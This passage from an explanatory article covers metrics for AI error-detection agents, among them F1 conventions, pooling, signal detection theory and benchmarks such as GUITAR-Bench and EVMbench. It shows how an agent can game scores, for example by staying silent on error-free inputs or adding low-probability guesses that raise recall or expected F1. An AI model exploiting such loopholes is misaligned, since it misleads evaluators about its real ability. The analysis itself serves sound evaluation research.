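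Exact-set match also becomes harder as the answer key grows. If an agent has an independent 90% chance of finding each error and never raises false alarms, it will return a complete list for 90% of inputs with one error but only 39% of inputs with nine. A benchmark with short answer keys will produce higher scores than one with long keys, even if the agent is equally good at finding each error.

Exact-set match can rise while F1 falls. This happened in the topic-classification experiments as one procedure ran for more rounds, because its answers settled into sets of labels that were consistent with one another but often wrong. Exact-set match counts only the sets that are entirely correct, so it can rise even when more sets are entirely wrong.

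### Inputs with no errors

When an input has no errors and an agent reports none, F1 is 0/0. Researchers need a convention for this case, and their choice determines how much an agent gains by reporting no errors.

A common convention sets precision to 1 when the agent reports no errors and recall to 1 when the answer key is empty. An agent that correctly reports nothing then has an F1 of 1. F1 is 0 if the agent reports errors in an error-free input or reports nothing for an input that has errors.

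Under pooling, an agent gets no credit for correctly reporting nothing on a sound input, because this adds nothing to any of the counts, but a false alarm on that input still lowers precision. *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of legal language tasks, therefore adds an artificial "no label" category during scoring. In one of its datasets, on unfair terms of service, 95.5% of the examples have no label. A system that never reported anything would have a pooled F1 of 0 without the extra category and above 0.9 with it.

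Taldir, Saeed and colleagues (2026) also treat "no error" as a label in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification*, which covers numerical errors in short C programs. If an agent reports an overflow in an error-free program, it gets one false alarm for "overflow" and one miss for "no error", so the mistake counts twice. Missing a program's only error also counts twice. Of the benchmark's 1,307 labels, 480 are "no error", so an agent that gave that answer for all 1,130 test cases would have a pooled F1 of 0.39.

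Another option is to score error-free inputs separately. *SketchJudge* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asks models to grade students' hand-drawn diagrams and name the types of error in the wrong ones. It averages F1 only over diagrams that are wrong according to the answer key and that the model also judged wrong, and it measures the right-or-wrong decisions by accuracy. F1 then gives no credit for reporting no errors on a correct diagram, but it also leaves out every faulty diagram that the model accepted as correct. It is therefore meaningful only alongside accuracy. On the physics diagrams, for example, the small model Qianfan-VL-8B had a higher F1 than GPT-5 (48.2% against 46.8%), although its right-or-wrong decisions were less accurate than coin tosses (45.9%, against 73.4% for GPT-5).

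An example with ten traces illustrates the effect of these conventions. Six traces are sound, and four have two errors each. A silent agent reports nothing. A working agent finds both errors in two of the faulty traces and one error in each of the other two. It also raises one false alarm on each of four of the sound traces.

| Convention | Silent agent | Working agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average over inputs, correct silence scores 1 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
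| Average only where key and agent both list errors | undefined | 0.83 |
| Pooled counts | 0 | 0.67 |
| Pooled counts with a "no error" label | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The silent agent scores higher than the working agent under the first convention because most of the traces are sound. That ranking may well be right for uses where false alarms on sound traces do serious harm. But a benchmark meant to measure how well agents find errors shouldn't give its highest score to an agent that finds none.

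### Why translation researchers pool their counts

This problem affects rankings of the automatic evaluators that mark errors in machine translations. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) tested language models as evaluators on 600 English–Russian translations annotated by professional linguists. They pooled their counts because averaging the translations' scores gives each translation equal weight, however many errors it has, and can overstate the performance of evaluators with low recall.

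This choice comes from *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* by Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026). To test it, they had four language models mark errors in translations, then deliberately made these evaluators worse by deleting some of their reports at random. In the test sets they used, between 18.9% and 77.4% of the translations had no errors in the answer key, and an evaluator scored 1 on such a translation if it reported no errors.

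Deleting more reports at random lowered pooled F1 but raised the average score over translations. Random deletion removes about the same fraction of correct and incorrect reports, so pooled precision stays roughly the same while recall falls. But it also empties some short lists, and an empty list scores 1 if the translation has no errors. Removing the report from every translation that had only one raised the average further.

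The same effect changed the ranking of 13 evaluators on data from the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). One version of the AutoLQA evaluator, with a precision of 24.4% and a recall of 5.8%, came last under pooling and first under averaging. Qwen3 235b, with a precision of 17.4% and a recall of 31.5%, came first under pooling and tenth under averaging.

This is strong evidence against averaging over translations when many have no errors and an empty list earns full marks on those. It doesn't show that every average over inputs is unreliable, because the gain from deleting reports depends on that scoring convention. If every input in a test set had errors, an empty list would always score 0. For their 2025 results, Perrella and colleagues pool only within each language pair and then average over the pairs, so that a pair with many errors doesn't dominate.

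WMT's organisers averaged F1 over documents in 2019 and 2020, and published both pooled and averaged results in 2025. Scores from different years are therefore not directly comparable.

Popov and colleagues follow the advice on pooling but not on matching. Perrella and colleagues recommend partial credit for partial overlap, so that evaluators gain nothing by marking long passages. Popov and colleagues give full credit for an overlap of even one character, because they want to know whether an evaluator found the error, not whether it marked the same boundaries. With partial credit, the F1 of their evaluator based on Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 47.3% to 36.8%.

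*Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) describes a system for finding errors in translations involving Arabic dialects. Its results show how much a small improvement can depend on such choices. Widening the marked passages raised the system's score by 0.0090 under the competition's rules, but by only 0.0019 under the measure that Perrella and colleagues recommend. The wider passages covered more of the real errors but also more correct text. Two other changes, adding passages on which several models agreed and merging fragments, raised the score under both measures.

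### When every wrong answer scores zero

Averaging over inputs also favours agents that report too much. Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, found this problem in the F1 that WMT's quality estimation competition adopted in 2023. For each translation, the score is 2C / (S + T), where S is the number of characters the evaluator marked, T is the number marked in the answer key, and C is the credit for characters marked in both. If a translation has no errors, T and C are 0, so an evaluator that wrongly marks one character scores 0, the same as one that marks a whole sentence.

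To measure the effect, Lyu and colleagues took human annotations and added up to six false errors to each, one at a time. Every addition lowered F1 when the translation had real errors, but only 17.3% did when it had none, because the first false error reduced the score from 1 to 0 and the rest changed nothing. An agent that has raised one false alarm on an error-free input can therefore raise more without further penalty. Pooling avoids this as long as the agent has at least one match elsewhere, because each additional false alarm increases the total number of reports and so lowers precision.

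The defect also matters when a system uses F1 to choose between its own answers. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, a model generates many candidate lists of errors and selects the one most similar, on average, to the others. If one of the others is empty, every non-empty candidate scores 0 against it, whether the candidate marks one character or a hundred.

Lyu and colleagues propose a replacement, SoftF1, which compares severity character by character. A character in a major error has the value 1, one in a minor error 0.5, and an unmarked one 0. Let D be the sum of the absolute differences between the two annotations, L the length of the translation, and A and B the total severity in the evaluator's annotation and the answer key. Then

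soft precision = 1 − D / (L + A), and soft recall = 1 − D / (L + B).

SoftF1 is the harmonic mean of soft precision and soft recall. For a correct translation of 200 characters, falsely marking one character as a major error gives a SoftF1 of 0.995, and marking 100 gives 0.57. In the test with added errors, SoftF1 fell every time.

However, SoftF1 is very lenient towards evaluators that report no errors. If the same translation has one major error ten characters long, an evaluator that reports nothing still scores 0.95, where ordinary F1 would give it 0. The choice of score also affects how well Lyu and colleagues' method appears to work. With Llama 3.3 70B and 256 candidates, selecting answers by SoftF1 gave a higher average SoftF1 than choosing the most probable answer (0.932 against 0.919), but a lower ordinary F1 (0.513 against 0.531). They acknowledge that evaluating a method with the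 score it optimises favours that method.

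## What do precision and recall each reveal about how an agent perceives failures?

Recall measures what share of the failures in an input an agent both notices and reports. Precision measures how well it separates failures from behaviour that is sound, or odd but harmless. Suppose that at step 29 of the 40-step trace the coding agent opened the same file twice. This was unusual but harmless, so the balanced reviewer's report of it is a false alarm, in which the reviewer noticed a real event but misjudged it as a failure.

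The table gives an example of each combination of high and low scores, including a new, scattered reviewer who reports steps 6, 9, 17 and 30.

| | High precision | Low precision |
|---|---|---|
| High recall | Balanced: 4 of 5 faults, 1 false alarm | Over-flagging: 5 of 5 faults, 15 false alarms |
| Low recall | Cautious: 2 of 5 faults, no false alarms | Scattered: 1 of 5 faults, 3 false alarms |

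The balanced reviewer can evidently tell faulty steps from sound ones, and the scattered reviewer does little better than guessing. The other two are harder to interpret. The cautious reviewer may have recognised only two faults, or may have suspected all five and reported only the two it was sure of. The over-flagging reviewer may be unable to tell an odd step from a faulty one, or may tell them apart fairly well but report every slight suspicion anyway. The right remedy depends on the explanation. Asking for more reports can help a reviewer who holds back, but it will only add false alarms if the reviewer doesn't recognise the faults.

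### Ability to discriminate and willingness to report

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people perceive uncertain signals, separates these explanations. It assumes every step gives the reviewer some evidence of a fault, and that faulty steps give more on average. The reviewer reports a step when the evidence exceeds a threshold.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, define the theory's two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the evidence from faulty steps and the evidence from sound ones, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two. A reviewer with a positive c is reluctant to report, and one with a negative c is eager. With H for recall and FA for fallout (the share of sound steps that the reviewer wrongly reports),

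d′ = z(H) − z(FA), and c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)].

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. It is infinite at proportions of 0 and 1, so researchers usually add half a case to each count and one case to each total. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas, with a similar correction, to models that refuse unsafe requests.

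The corrected formulas give the balanced, cautious and over-flagging reviewers d′ values of 2.4, 2.0 and 1.6, and c values of 0.5, 1.2 and −0.6. The criteria differ clearly, but five faults are too few to rank the reviewers' abilities. If the cautious reviewer had found one more fault, its d′ would also have been 2.4.

Over many traces, recall (H) and fallout (FA) for a fixed d′ lie on the curve H = Φ(z(FA) + d′), where Φ is the inverse of z. The table applies this formula to two hypothetical agents, with d′ values of 2 and 1, on traces in which one step in eight is faulty.

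| Share of sound steps reported | Stronger agent: recall | Stronger agent: precision | Weaker agent: recall | Weaker agent: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| 5% | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| 43% | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

The stronger agent resembles the cautious reviewer in the first row and the over-flagging reviewer in the last, although its ability is the same in both. If an evaluator tested the stronger agent at its strictest setting and the weaker agent at its loosest, the weaker agent would have more than twice the recall (0.79 against 0.37) and a quarter of the precision. The evaluator could not tell from those scores which agent discriminates better, but the full curves show that the stronger agent does, because it has higher recall at every level of fallout.

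An evaluator who can count the sound steps could calculate d′ from a single pair of precision and recall scores and the base rate, but only by assuming that the evidence from faulty and sound steps has the same spread. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested that assumption on three small language models answering factual questions, with each model's confidence as the evidence and correct answers as the signal. The spreads differed in all 42 conditions. For a free-text review, d′ can't be calculated this way because there is no fallout.

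### Two models with the same accuracy

Two models can get similar scores but make opposite errors. Dong and colleagues tested whether models call a software tool only when a request requires one, which poses the same problem as deciding when to report a failure. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), which averages the share of requests needing a tool where the model called it and the share of other requests where it didn't. But gemma-2-9b seldom called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most requests, including many that didn't need it.

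They also changed the criterion without retraining the models on correct answers. First they added a fixed direction to a model's internal activations, which made it more willing to act. Then they trained the model to imitate this altered copy of itself. In four models from three developers, the criterion moved with no significant change in sensitivity, whereas training on correct answers changed both. This is good evidence that willingness to act is partly separate from sensitivity in these models, although the experiments used yes-or-no questions and tool calls instead of lists of errors.

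### How to vary an agent's willingness

Tracing a precision-recall curve requires several settings of the same agent. One way to get these is to ask the agent for a confidence level with each report, then compute precision and recall for the most confident reports and for progressively longer lists. Cacioli notes that the area under such a curve, a common summary of ability, doesn't show where on the curve a model normally operates. A user needs to know both the model's ability and its normal operating point.

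Another option is to vary the instructions. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares 12 prompts for finding errors in 1,000 proofs, all using one model, GPT-OSS 120B. With a prompt called "Extreme Skeptic", the model missed few faulty proofs but rejected more sound ones. With a prompt to look for false lemmas, it rarely rejected a sound proof but missed many errors.

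*HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well models detect invented citations. Shorter instructions cut GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate from 58% to 21%, while the ranking of the four models stayed almost the same across four prompts. The sample had only 150 citations, but the change is large enough to treat a false-alarm rate as a property of a model and its prompt together.

Earlier material in the conversation can have a similar effect. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) describes models that checked reasoning traces after seeing a previous audit and repair. They raised fewer false alarms, but their detection rate for faulty traces fell by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. The experiment found no improvement in their ability to tell faulty traces from sound ones, though it could have missed a small improvement. The models were still more useful, because they had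 been raising many false alarms and lost few detections.

Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, works badly as a way to vary willingness. Cacioli expected it to change only the criterion, but raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 also increased the area under the curve by 0.07 to 0.15, because it changed the answers as well as the confidence in them. One model's share of correct answers fell from 59% to 34% over the same range, so the larger area did not reflect greater knowledge.

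### GUITAR-Bench: where a missed defect gets lost

Signal detection theory assumes that the agent has examined every place where an error could be. That is reasonable for a 40-step trace but not for software that an agent must explore. *GUITAR-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 working web applications containing 95 deliberately inserted defects, and told them only to explore each application and report what was wrong.

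Ten of the applications were open-source projects, and ten imitated commercial products such as Gmail. To make the defects realistic, the researchers collected 3,595 repairs from real projects and identified 26 recurring patterns in them. A language model then inserted defects that followed these patterns. The researchers replayed each one on a clean copy and a defective copy of the application, and kept it only if the expected symptom appeared in the defective copy alone. Human reviewers then accepted 95 of 103 defects.

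The agents saw only screenshots and had 300 actions, such as clicks and keystrokes, per application. Recall ranged from 6.3% for Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo to 72.6% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 had 42.1% recall in a simple harness (the software that supplies a model's screenshots, notes and tools).

Wang and colleagues distinguish three ways to miss a defect. The agent may never reach the part of the application that contains it, may reach that part without doing what makes the defect appear, or may see the defect without recognising it. Their percentages imply roughly these counts for Opus 5.5:

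| Outcome for the 95 defects | Claude Code | Simple harness |
|---|---|---|
| Not reached | 5 | 15 |
| Reached but not triggered | 11 | 15 |
| Triggered but not recognised | 10 | 25 |
| Found | 69 | 40 |

Only the third row covers failures to recognise something that had appeared on the screen. Claude Code recognised 87% of the defects it triggered, and the simple harness recognised 62%. These figures are closer to what people usually mean by perception than overall recall, which was 73% and 42% respectively.

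In one application, for example, a "Create" button stopped working whenever the search box contained text. None of the six models in the simple harness found this defect. In nearly all the runs that reached the button and missed the defect, the agent never clicked "Create" while a search was active, so the failure never occurred. In another application, a converter to Roman numerals dropped the final I. An agent entered 421, got CDXX instead of CDXXI, noted that the converter "works normally", and moved on. Both defects count as misses, but an agent would need a better plan of what to try to find the first, and would need to check results more closely to find the second.

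Exploring more does not always lead an agent to find more defects. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached more of the defects than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (87% against 82%) but found slightly fewer (25% against 27%). It also triggered a larger share of the defects it reached, so its recall was lower because it recognized fewer of the defects it triggered. Recognition also limits how much a larger budget helps. Extending the budget from 300 to 500 actions raised recall by 10.5 points for Opus 5.5 in the simple harness and by only 3.2 points for Claude Code.

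Commercial code-review systems can also lose an error after finding it. Kodus' *We ran 20 experiments to improve AI code review recall* describes a system that collects possible bugs, then filters them before posting comments. If a bug is missing from the final review, the system may have found it and then filtered it out. Kodus, which sells such a system, now measures the list of bugs both before and after filtering.

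### Did Claude Code just report more?

Higher recall can come from longer lists, so Wang and colleagues also counted reports. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 made 237, compared with 383 for the same model in the simple harness. It had higher recall and higher precision. (Precision is low throughout, partly because some unmatched reports describe genuine defects that the researchers had not inserted.)

| Model | Simple harness: recall | Simple harness: precision | Claude Code: recall | Claude Code: precision |
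|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 42.1% | 11.0% | 72.6% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27.4% | 10.0% | 24.2% | 12.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18.9% | 5.6% | 23.2% | 4.3% |

Under signal detection theory, an agent that only lowers its threshold for reporting gains recall but loses precision. Opus 5.5 gained both, so greater willingness to report cannot explain its improvement. Better exploration explains some of the improvement, since the agent encountered ten more defects, but better recognition explains a larger share.

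The results for the other two models could reflect a change only in their willingness to report errors. In Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash became more selective and found slightly less, while GLM-5.3-Flash found slightly more and was wrong more often. But these changes are small enough to be chance, since recall across four runs with the simple harness varied from 15.8% to 27.4% for DeepSeek and from 18.9% to 31.6% for GLM.

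### Finding the right sentence and misjudging it

Recognition itself has parts. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) shows this with pairs of medical notes that differ by one sentence. For example, one note might name the wrong bacterium as the cause of an infection, while the other names the right one. The model sees each note separately, says whether the note contains an error, and quotes the evidence for its verdict. It gets credit for a pair only if it flags the faulty note and clears the correct one.

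This design exposes models that give the same answer for every note, because a model that flags everything, or nothing, gets no pair right. A model that answered at random would get 25% of pairs right when the two kinds of note are equally common. Thirteen of the 15 models in the study did worse than that. Some tended to answer "no error" in one language and to flag too often in another.

In most cases where a model flagged both notes, it had quoted the faulty sentence from the faulty note but had not recognised that the corresponding sentence in the other note was correct. Recall would count all the faulty notes in these cases as found, and the false alarms would lower only precision.

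A model that can discriminate between faulty and correct notes may still score below 25%, because this measure also depends on how readily it flags notes. For example, a model that flags 97% of faulty notes and 80% of correct ones has a d′ of about 1. But if its verdicts on the two notes in a pair were independent, it would get only 0.97 × 0.20, or 19%, of pairs right. Zhang and Beheshti therefore also compare each model's score with the product of its own rates of flagging faulty notes and passing correct ones.

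### Errors that appear only when a list is allowed

The number of errors an agent may name also affects which of its habits an evaluator can see. For example, Tang and colleagues gave the same models the 97 student programs in PyMETA that have expert lists of errors, and asked them to name one error in each program under one set of instructions and all the errors under another. The last column of the table covers the 45 programs in which the experts found no logic error (a fault that lets a program run but give wrong results).

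| Model | Exact-set match | Sample-averaged F1 | Micro F1 | Macro F1 | Unfounded logic errors in lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47.4% | 80.8% | 80.9% | 70.2% | 21 of 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 48.5% | 81.1% | 80.5% | 67.4% | 24 of 45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 43.3% | 79.7% | 79.0% | 64.1% | 22 of 45 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.3% | 78.7% | 78.4% | 64.1% | 26 of 45 |

Gemini scores highest on exact-set match and sample-averaged F1, and GPT-5.5 scores highest on micro and macro F1, but the differences are too small to identify a best model. The 95% intervals for exact-set match are about 38–59% for Gemini and 38–58% for GPT-5.5.

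When the models could give only one label, none named a logic error in any of the 45 programs. When they could give several, between 47% and 58% of their answers included one. They listed another error first in all but four of these answers, all from Gemini. The single-label test could therefore hide the models' tendency to report logic errors, since a model that names only its first choice would leave the logic error out.

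Reporting unfounded logic errors explains much of the gap between F1 and exact-set match. GPT-5.5 returned a wrong or incomplete list for 51 of the 97 programs, and 21 of those lists included an unfounded logic error. The share for the other three models is also between 40% and 48%. A list with an unfounded error can still name every real error, so it can have perfect recall but lower precision.

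The reason the models add the label is less clear. Tang and colleagues point out that the prompt, the number of labels allowed and the scoring rule all changed together. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of allowing several labels from the effects of the other two changes. The multi-label prompt told the models to imagine repairing the obvious errors and then check whether the program would still fail. Its only worked example ended with a logic error, which may also have encouraged them to add one. The experts' lists depended on which repairs they chose, so a different repair might have left a logic error in some of these programs.

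### Too many diagnoses for one patient

In psychiatric diagnosis, over-reporting means over-diagnosis. *MENTALBENCH* (2026) contains 24,750 invented patient cases based on the criteria in DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders. In 13,050 of them, a detail in the description rules out all but one of the four listed diagnoses. In another 6,525, that detail is missing, so two diagnoses remain possible and the correct answer names both. The instructions for both kinds of case ask for one or more answers.

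The table includes an estimate of how many diagnoses each model named per case, derived from its precision and recall.

| Model | One correct: precision | One correct: recall | One correct: diagnoses named | Two correct: precision | Two correct: recall | Two correct: diagnoses named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.51 | 0.96 | 1.9 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.54 | 0.96 | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.8 |
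| Qwen 3 235B | 0.57 | 0.96 | 1.7 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.3 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.2 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.1 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 1.2 |

When only one diagnosis was correct, every model nearly always included it, with a recall between 0.93 and 0.96. The three open models had a precision of only 0.51 to 0.57 because they usually added a second diagnosis. When two diagnoses were correct, the three closed models often named just one.

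Each model listed about the same number of diagnoses whether one or two were correct. A model that usually names two therefore does well when two are correct but over-diagnoses when only one is, while a model that usually names one misses a diagnosis when two are correct. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may adapt better to each case.

In a further experiment, all the models performed well when told to choose exactly one diagnosis in the cases with one correct answer. They could usually pick out the best-supported diagnosis but had trouble deciding whether a second one belonged on the list. However, the instruction makes the task much easier because it prevents over-diagnosis.

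Willingness explains only part of the difference between open and closed models. If we treat the four options in each one-diagnosis case as separate yes-or-no decisions, d′ is about 2.2 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The calculation is rough because a model's decisions about the four options aren't independent, but it suggests that the closed model was also better at telling correct options from incorrect ones.

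### What scores per error type add

An overall score can hide large differences between types of error. In GUITAR-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had similar overall recall, but Gemini found more of the controls that did nothing (37% against 26%), while DeepSeek found more of the actions that gave a wrong result (29% against 16%). The better choice for a team therefore depends partly on which kind of defect its software tends to have.

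Scores by type can also indicate what makes an error hard to notice. Claude Code found 75% of the defects whose symptom appeared on the screen where the agent triggered them, and 50% of those whose symptom appeared only after the agent left that screen. To find the second kind, an agent must connect what it sees with something it did earlier. The 50% figure is based on only eight defects.

False alarms are harder to sort by type than missed defects, because the answer key lists a type for each defect, while a false alarm has only the type that the agent gives it. GUITAR-Bench's agents wrote free-text reports without types, so its scores by type cover only recall. PyMETA's models had to choose labels, which revealed the unfounded logic errors.

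Instructions can affect a model's detection of one type of error far more than another. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tests a judge model that labels errors in chains of reasoning. Its detection rate for omissions varied by 59 percentage points between prompts, while its detection of contradictions and invented claims stayed high under two of the prompts. An evaluator who used only the prompt with the lowest rate might have concluded that the model could not recognise omissions.

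### Behaviour and perception

All these scores describe what an agent reports under particular conditions. Inferring what the agent perceives requires further evidence, because its report can differ from the information the model holds internally. *Represented but misread* (2026) makes this distinction for models that judge whether a text is AI-written, and finds that post-training (the later stages of training, which shape how a model responds) changes how models read out what they represent.

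When an evaluator asks an agent "Is this step faulty?", a preference for answering "no" could look like an inability to see faults. Dong and colleagues detected this kind of preference by reversing some of their questions, so that "no" meant that the model should act. For four of the 16 models they tested this way, most of the apparent reluctance to act was a preference for answering "no".

A miss in one run may also be due to chance. Wang and colleagues found that GLM-5.3-Flash detected 25% of GUITAR-Bench's defects in an average run with the simple harness, but 45% across four runs combined. The model and its instructions were the same each time, so the model was capable of finding many of the defects it missed in any one run.

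## Why can an agent that flags too much still score well?

Recall never falls when an agent adds a report, however unlikely the report is to be right. Recall is M/K, where M is the number of matches and K is the number of real errors in the answer key. An extra report can raise M but can't lower it, and K is fixed. GLM-5.3-Flash found more of GUITAR-Bench's defects in four combined runs than in one, partly because four runs produce a longer list.

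Even random guesses raise recall. If a reviewer picks steps of the 40-step trace at random, average recall is 0.25 after 10 reports, 0.50 after 20 and 1.00 after 40, while average precision stays at 0.125. A competent reviewer reports the clearest faults first and then moves on to less certain ones, so precision usually falls as the list grows. Buckland and Gey, in *The Relationship between Recall and Precision*, note that studies of document search have found the same tendency.

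A detector's recall can vary widely depending on how many false alarms it is allowed. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) tests fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, and limits the share of legitimate sessions that a detector may flag. One detector had a recall of 0.26 with the limit at 1%, 0.44 at 5% and 10%, and 0.69 at 20%. Random flagging would give a recall of about 0.20 at the 20% limit, so the detector does recognise fraud. But readers can tell little about how well it does so from a recall of 0.69 unless they also know the limit.

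### Recall for faults that a judge could not see

*trajectory-judge* (2026) shows that a judge model can have substantial recall on faults it cannot detect. The benchmark inserts faults into clean traces of agents that handle requests such as refunds. One judge sees only the outcome of each trace. For 200 of the faults, its input was the same as for the clean version, so it could not detect them. Its recall on the four types of fault involved still ranged from 34% to 76%.

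The judge got these scores because it also flagged many clean traces, including 13 of 17 in which the agent correctly refunded the full price. A second judge, which used the same model but was given the individual steps, flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 clean traces.

The benchmark tells these cases apart by subtracting the rate at which a judge flags the clean versions from the rate at which it flags the faulty ones. The difference is 0 for the first judge and 1 for the second. Similarly, subtracting fallout (the false-alarm rate on sound steps) from recall for the reviewers of the 40-step trace gives 0.77 for the balanced reviewer, 0.57 for the over-flagging one and 0.40 for the cautious one. Random guessing gives 0 on average at any list length.

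### Credit for a right answer anywhere in the list

Some benchmarks have one known error per input and give full credit if any of the agent's reports names it. Suppose each report has an independent 20% chance of naming the error. An agent that makes one report per input gets credit on 20% of inputs, an agent that makes five on 67%, and an agent that makes ten on 89%.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of score for 265 real code changes that each introduced a security flaw. Its main measure, target recall, is the share of changes for which at least one of the agent's findings explains the flaw. It ranged from 32.5% to 78.1% across eight models.

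A strict matching rule makes lucky guesses harder. To get credit for a finding, the agent must explain what triggers the flaw, which operation becomes unsafe and what protection is missing. In 68% of the misses, the agent had reported something in a file that contained the flaw but had described the wrong mechanism. A rule that checked only the file would have counted all of these as successes, and an agent could have satisfied it by writing a vague warning about every file in the change.

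The number of findings an agent reports may still affect the results. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised target recall by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, but it also produced more findings and cost more. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered target recall by 8.3 points, mostly because it more often reported nothing. The extra findings could explain the harness's higher recall, but so could the extra analysis behind its higher cost.

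Yang and colleagues therefore also publish the number of findings per task and Hit@1, the share of tasks in which the first finding is correct. Adding findings to the end of a list can't change Hit@1. The textbook page *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* describes a more general approach for search engines, in which precision and recall are computed over only the first k results.

An agent can raise many false alarms and still score well on the detection task in OpenAI's EVMbench, because the score measures only the recall of flaws that human auditors had found. The benchmark tests agents on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. OpenAI says in *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) that it has no reliable way to tell whether an agent's additional findings are real. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) tested more combinations of models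 and harnesses, and the best one detected 47.5% of the flaws. They warn that current benchmarks, including their own, don't penalise false alarms, so agents are probably further from replacing human auditors than the scores suggest.

Even when a score favours long lists, agents may not produce them. OpenAI found that agents sometimes stopped after finding one flaw when they should have continued through the whole program. On GUITAR-Bench, where recall is also the main score, Wang and colleagues confirmed that the leading agent had not won by reporting more. Long lists are a greater risk when developers train or tune an agent to maximise recall.

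In other cases, the agent with the best recall does over-flag. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (Xue, 2026), two models audited records of AI agents' actions, each with zero, one or two inserted defects. Separate programs checked that each answer key listed every violation of the stated rules. When there were two defects, deepseek-v4-pro named both more often than glm-5 did, so a ranking by recall alone would have favoured it. But its precision was 0.149, which means about one finding in seven was right, and it reported defects in 98 of the 100 clean records. It returned exactly the right pair in only 21 of 100 cases.

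### The F1 of flagging everything

F1 counts false alarms, which limits what an agent gains by flagging more items, but an agent that flags everything can still have a respectable F1 if errors are common. DeepSource, which sells code-review software, chose F1 as its main score because it "can't be gamed by either failure mode", meaning excessive silence or excessive noise, but that claim is too strong.

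Suppose an input has S places that could contain an error and a share b of them do, so b is the base rate. An agent that flags every place makes S reports and finds all bS errors. Putting these numbers into 2M / (N + K) gives

F1 = 2bS / (S + bS) = 2b / (1 + b).

The number of places cancels out, so this score depends only on the base rate.

| Base rate | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 |
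| 5% | 0.10 |
| 12.5% (the 40-step trace) | 0.22 |
| 29% (TRAIL, all steps) | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.67 |

The last row is relevant to DeepSource's comparison, where roughly half of the code changes are sound. A tool that flagged every change would have an F1 of about 0.67 if flagging alone earned credit.

In TRAIL, Deshpande and colleagues list at least one error in 575 of 1,987 steps. An agent that flagged every step would have an F1 of 1,150/2,562, or about 0.45. Its F1 would be about 0.56 on the GAIA traces alone and 0.32 on the software traces, where faulty steps are rarer.

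These figures are comparable only with scores that also use one yes-or-no decision per step and pool the counts over all traces. They can't be used to judge whether a category F1 or a joint accuracy on TRAIL is good, because those measures also depend on the kind of error.

Indiscriminate flagging scores much lower when the agent must also name the kind of error. If each step of the 40-step trace could have any of four kinds of error, there would be 160 combinations of step and kind, of which five are correct. An agent that reported all 160 would have an F1 of 10/165, or 0.06, compared with 0.22 for flagging every step without naming the kind.

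Evaluators should therefore compare any F1 score with the score for flagging everything, which they can calculate whenever they can count the places an agent could flag. On CodeTracer, for example, GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.19 for finding faulty steps. With pooled counts, flagging every step would match that score if about 10% of the steps were faulty, and would beat it if more were.

### When does one more report raise F1?

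An agent doesn't have to flag everything to benefit from guessing. Suppose it has M matches in N reports, the answer key has K entries, and the agent is considering one more report with a probability p of being a new match. The expected F1 after adding it is 2(M + p) / (N + K + 1). This is higher than the current F1 if

2(M + p) / (N + K + 1) > 2M / (N + K).

Multiplying both sides by the denominators and cancelling the common terms leaves p(N + K) > M, or

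p > M / (N + K) = F1 / 2.

One more report raises expected F1 whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F1. F1 can't be higher than 1, so a report that is more likely right than wrong always raises expected F1, and one that is probably wrong often does too.

Take an agent that has made five reports on the 40-step trace, only one of them correct. Its F1 is 2/10, or 0.20, so a further report needs a chance of just over 10%. Four faults remain among the 35 steps it has not reported, which gives a random guess a chance of 4/35, or 11%. Guessing pays, and it keeps paying until the agent has flagged every step:

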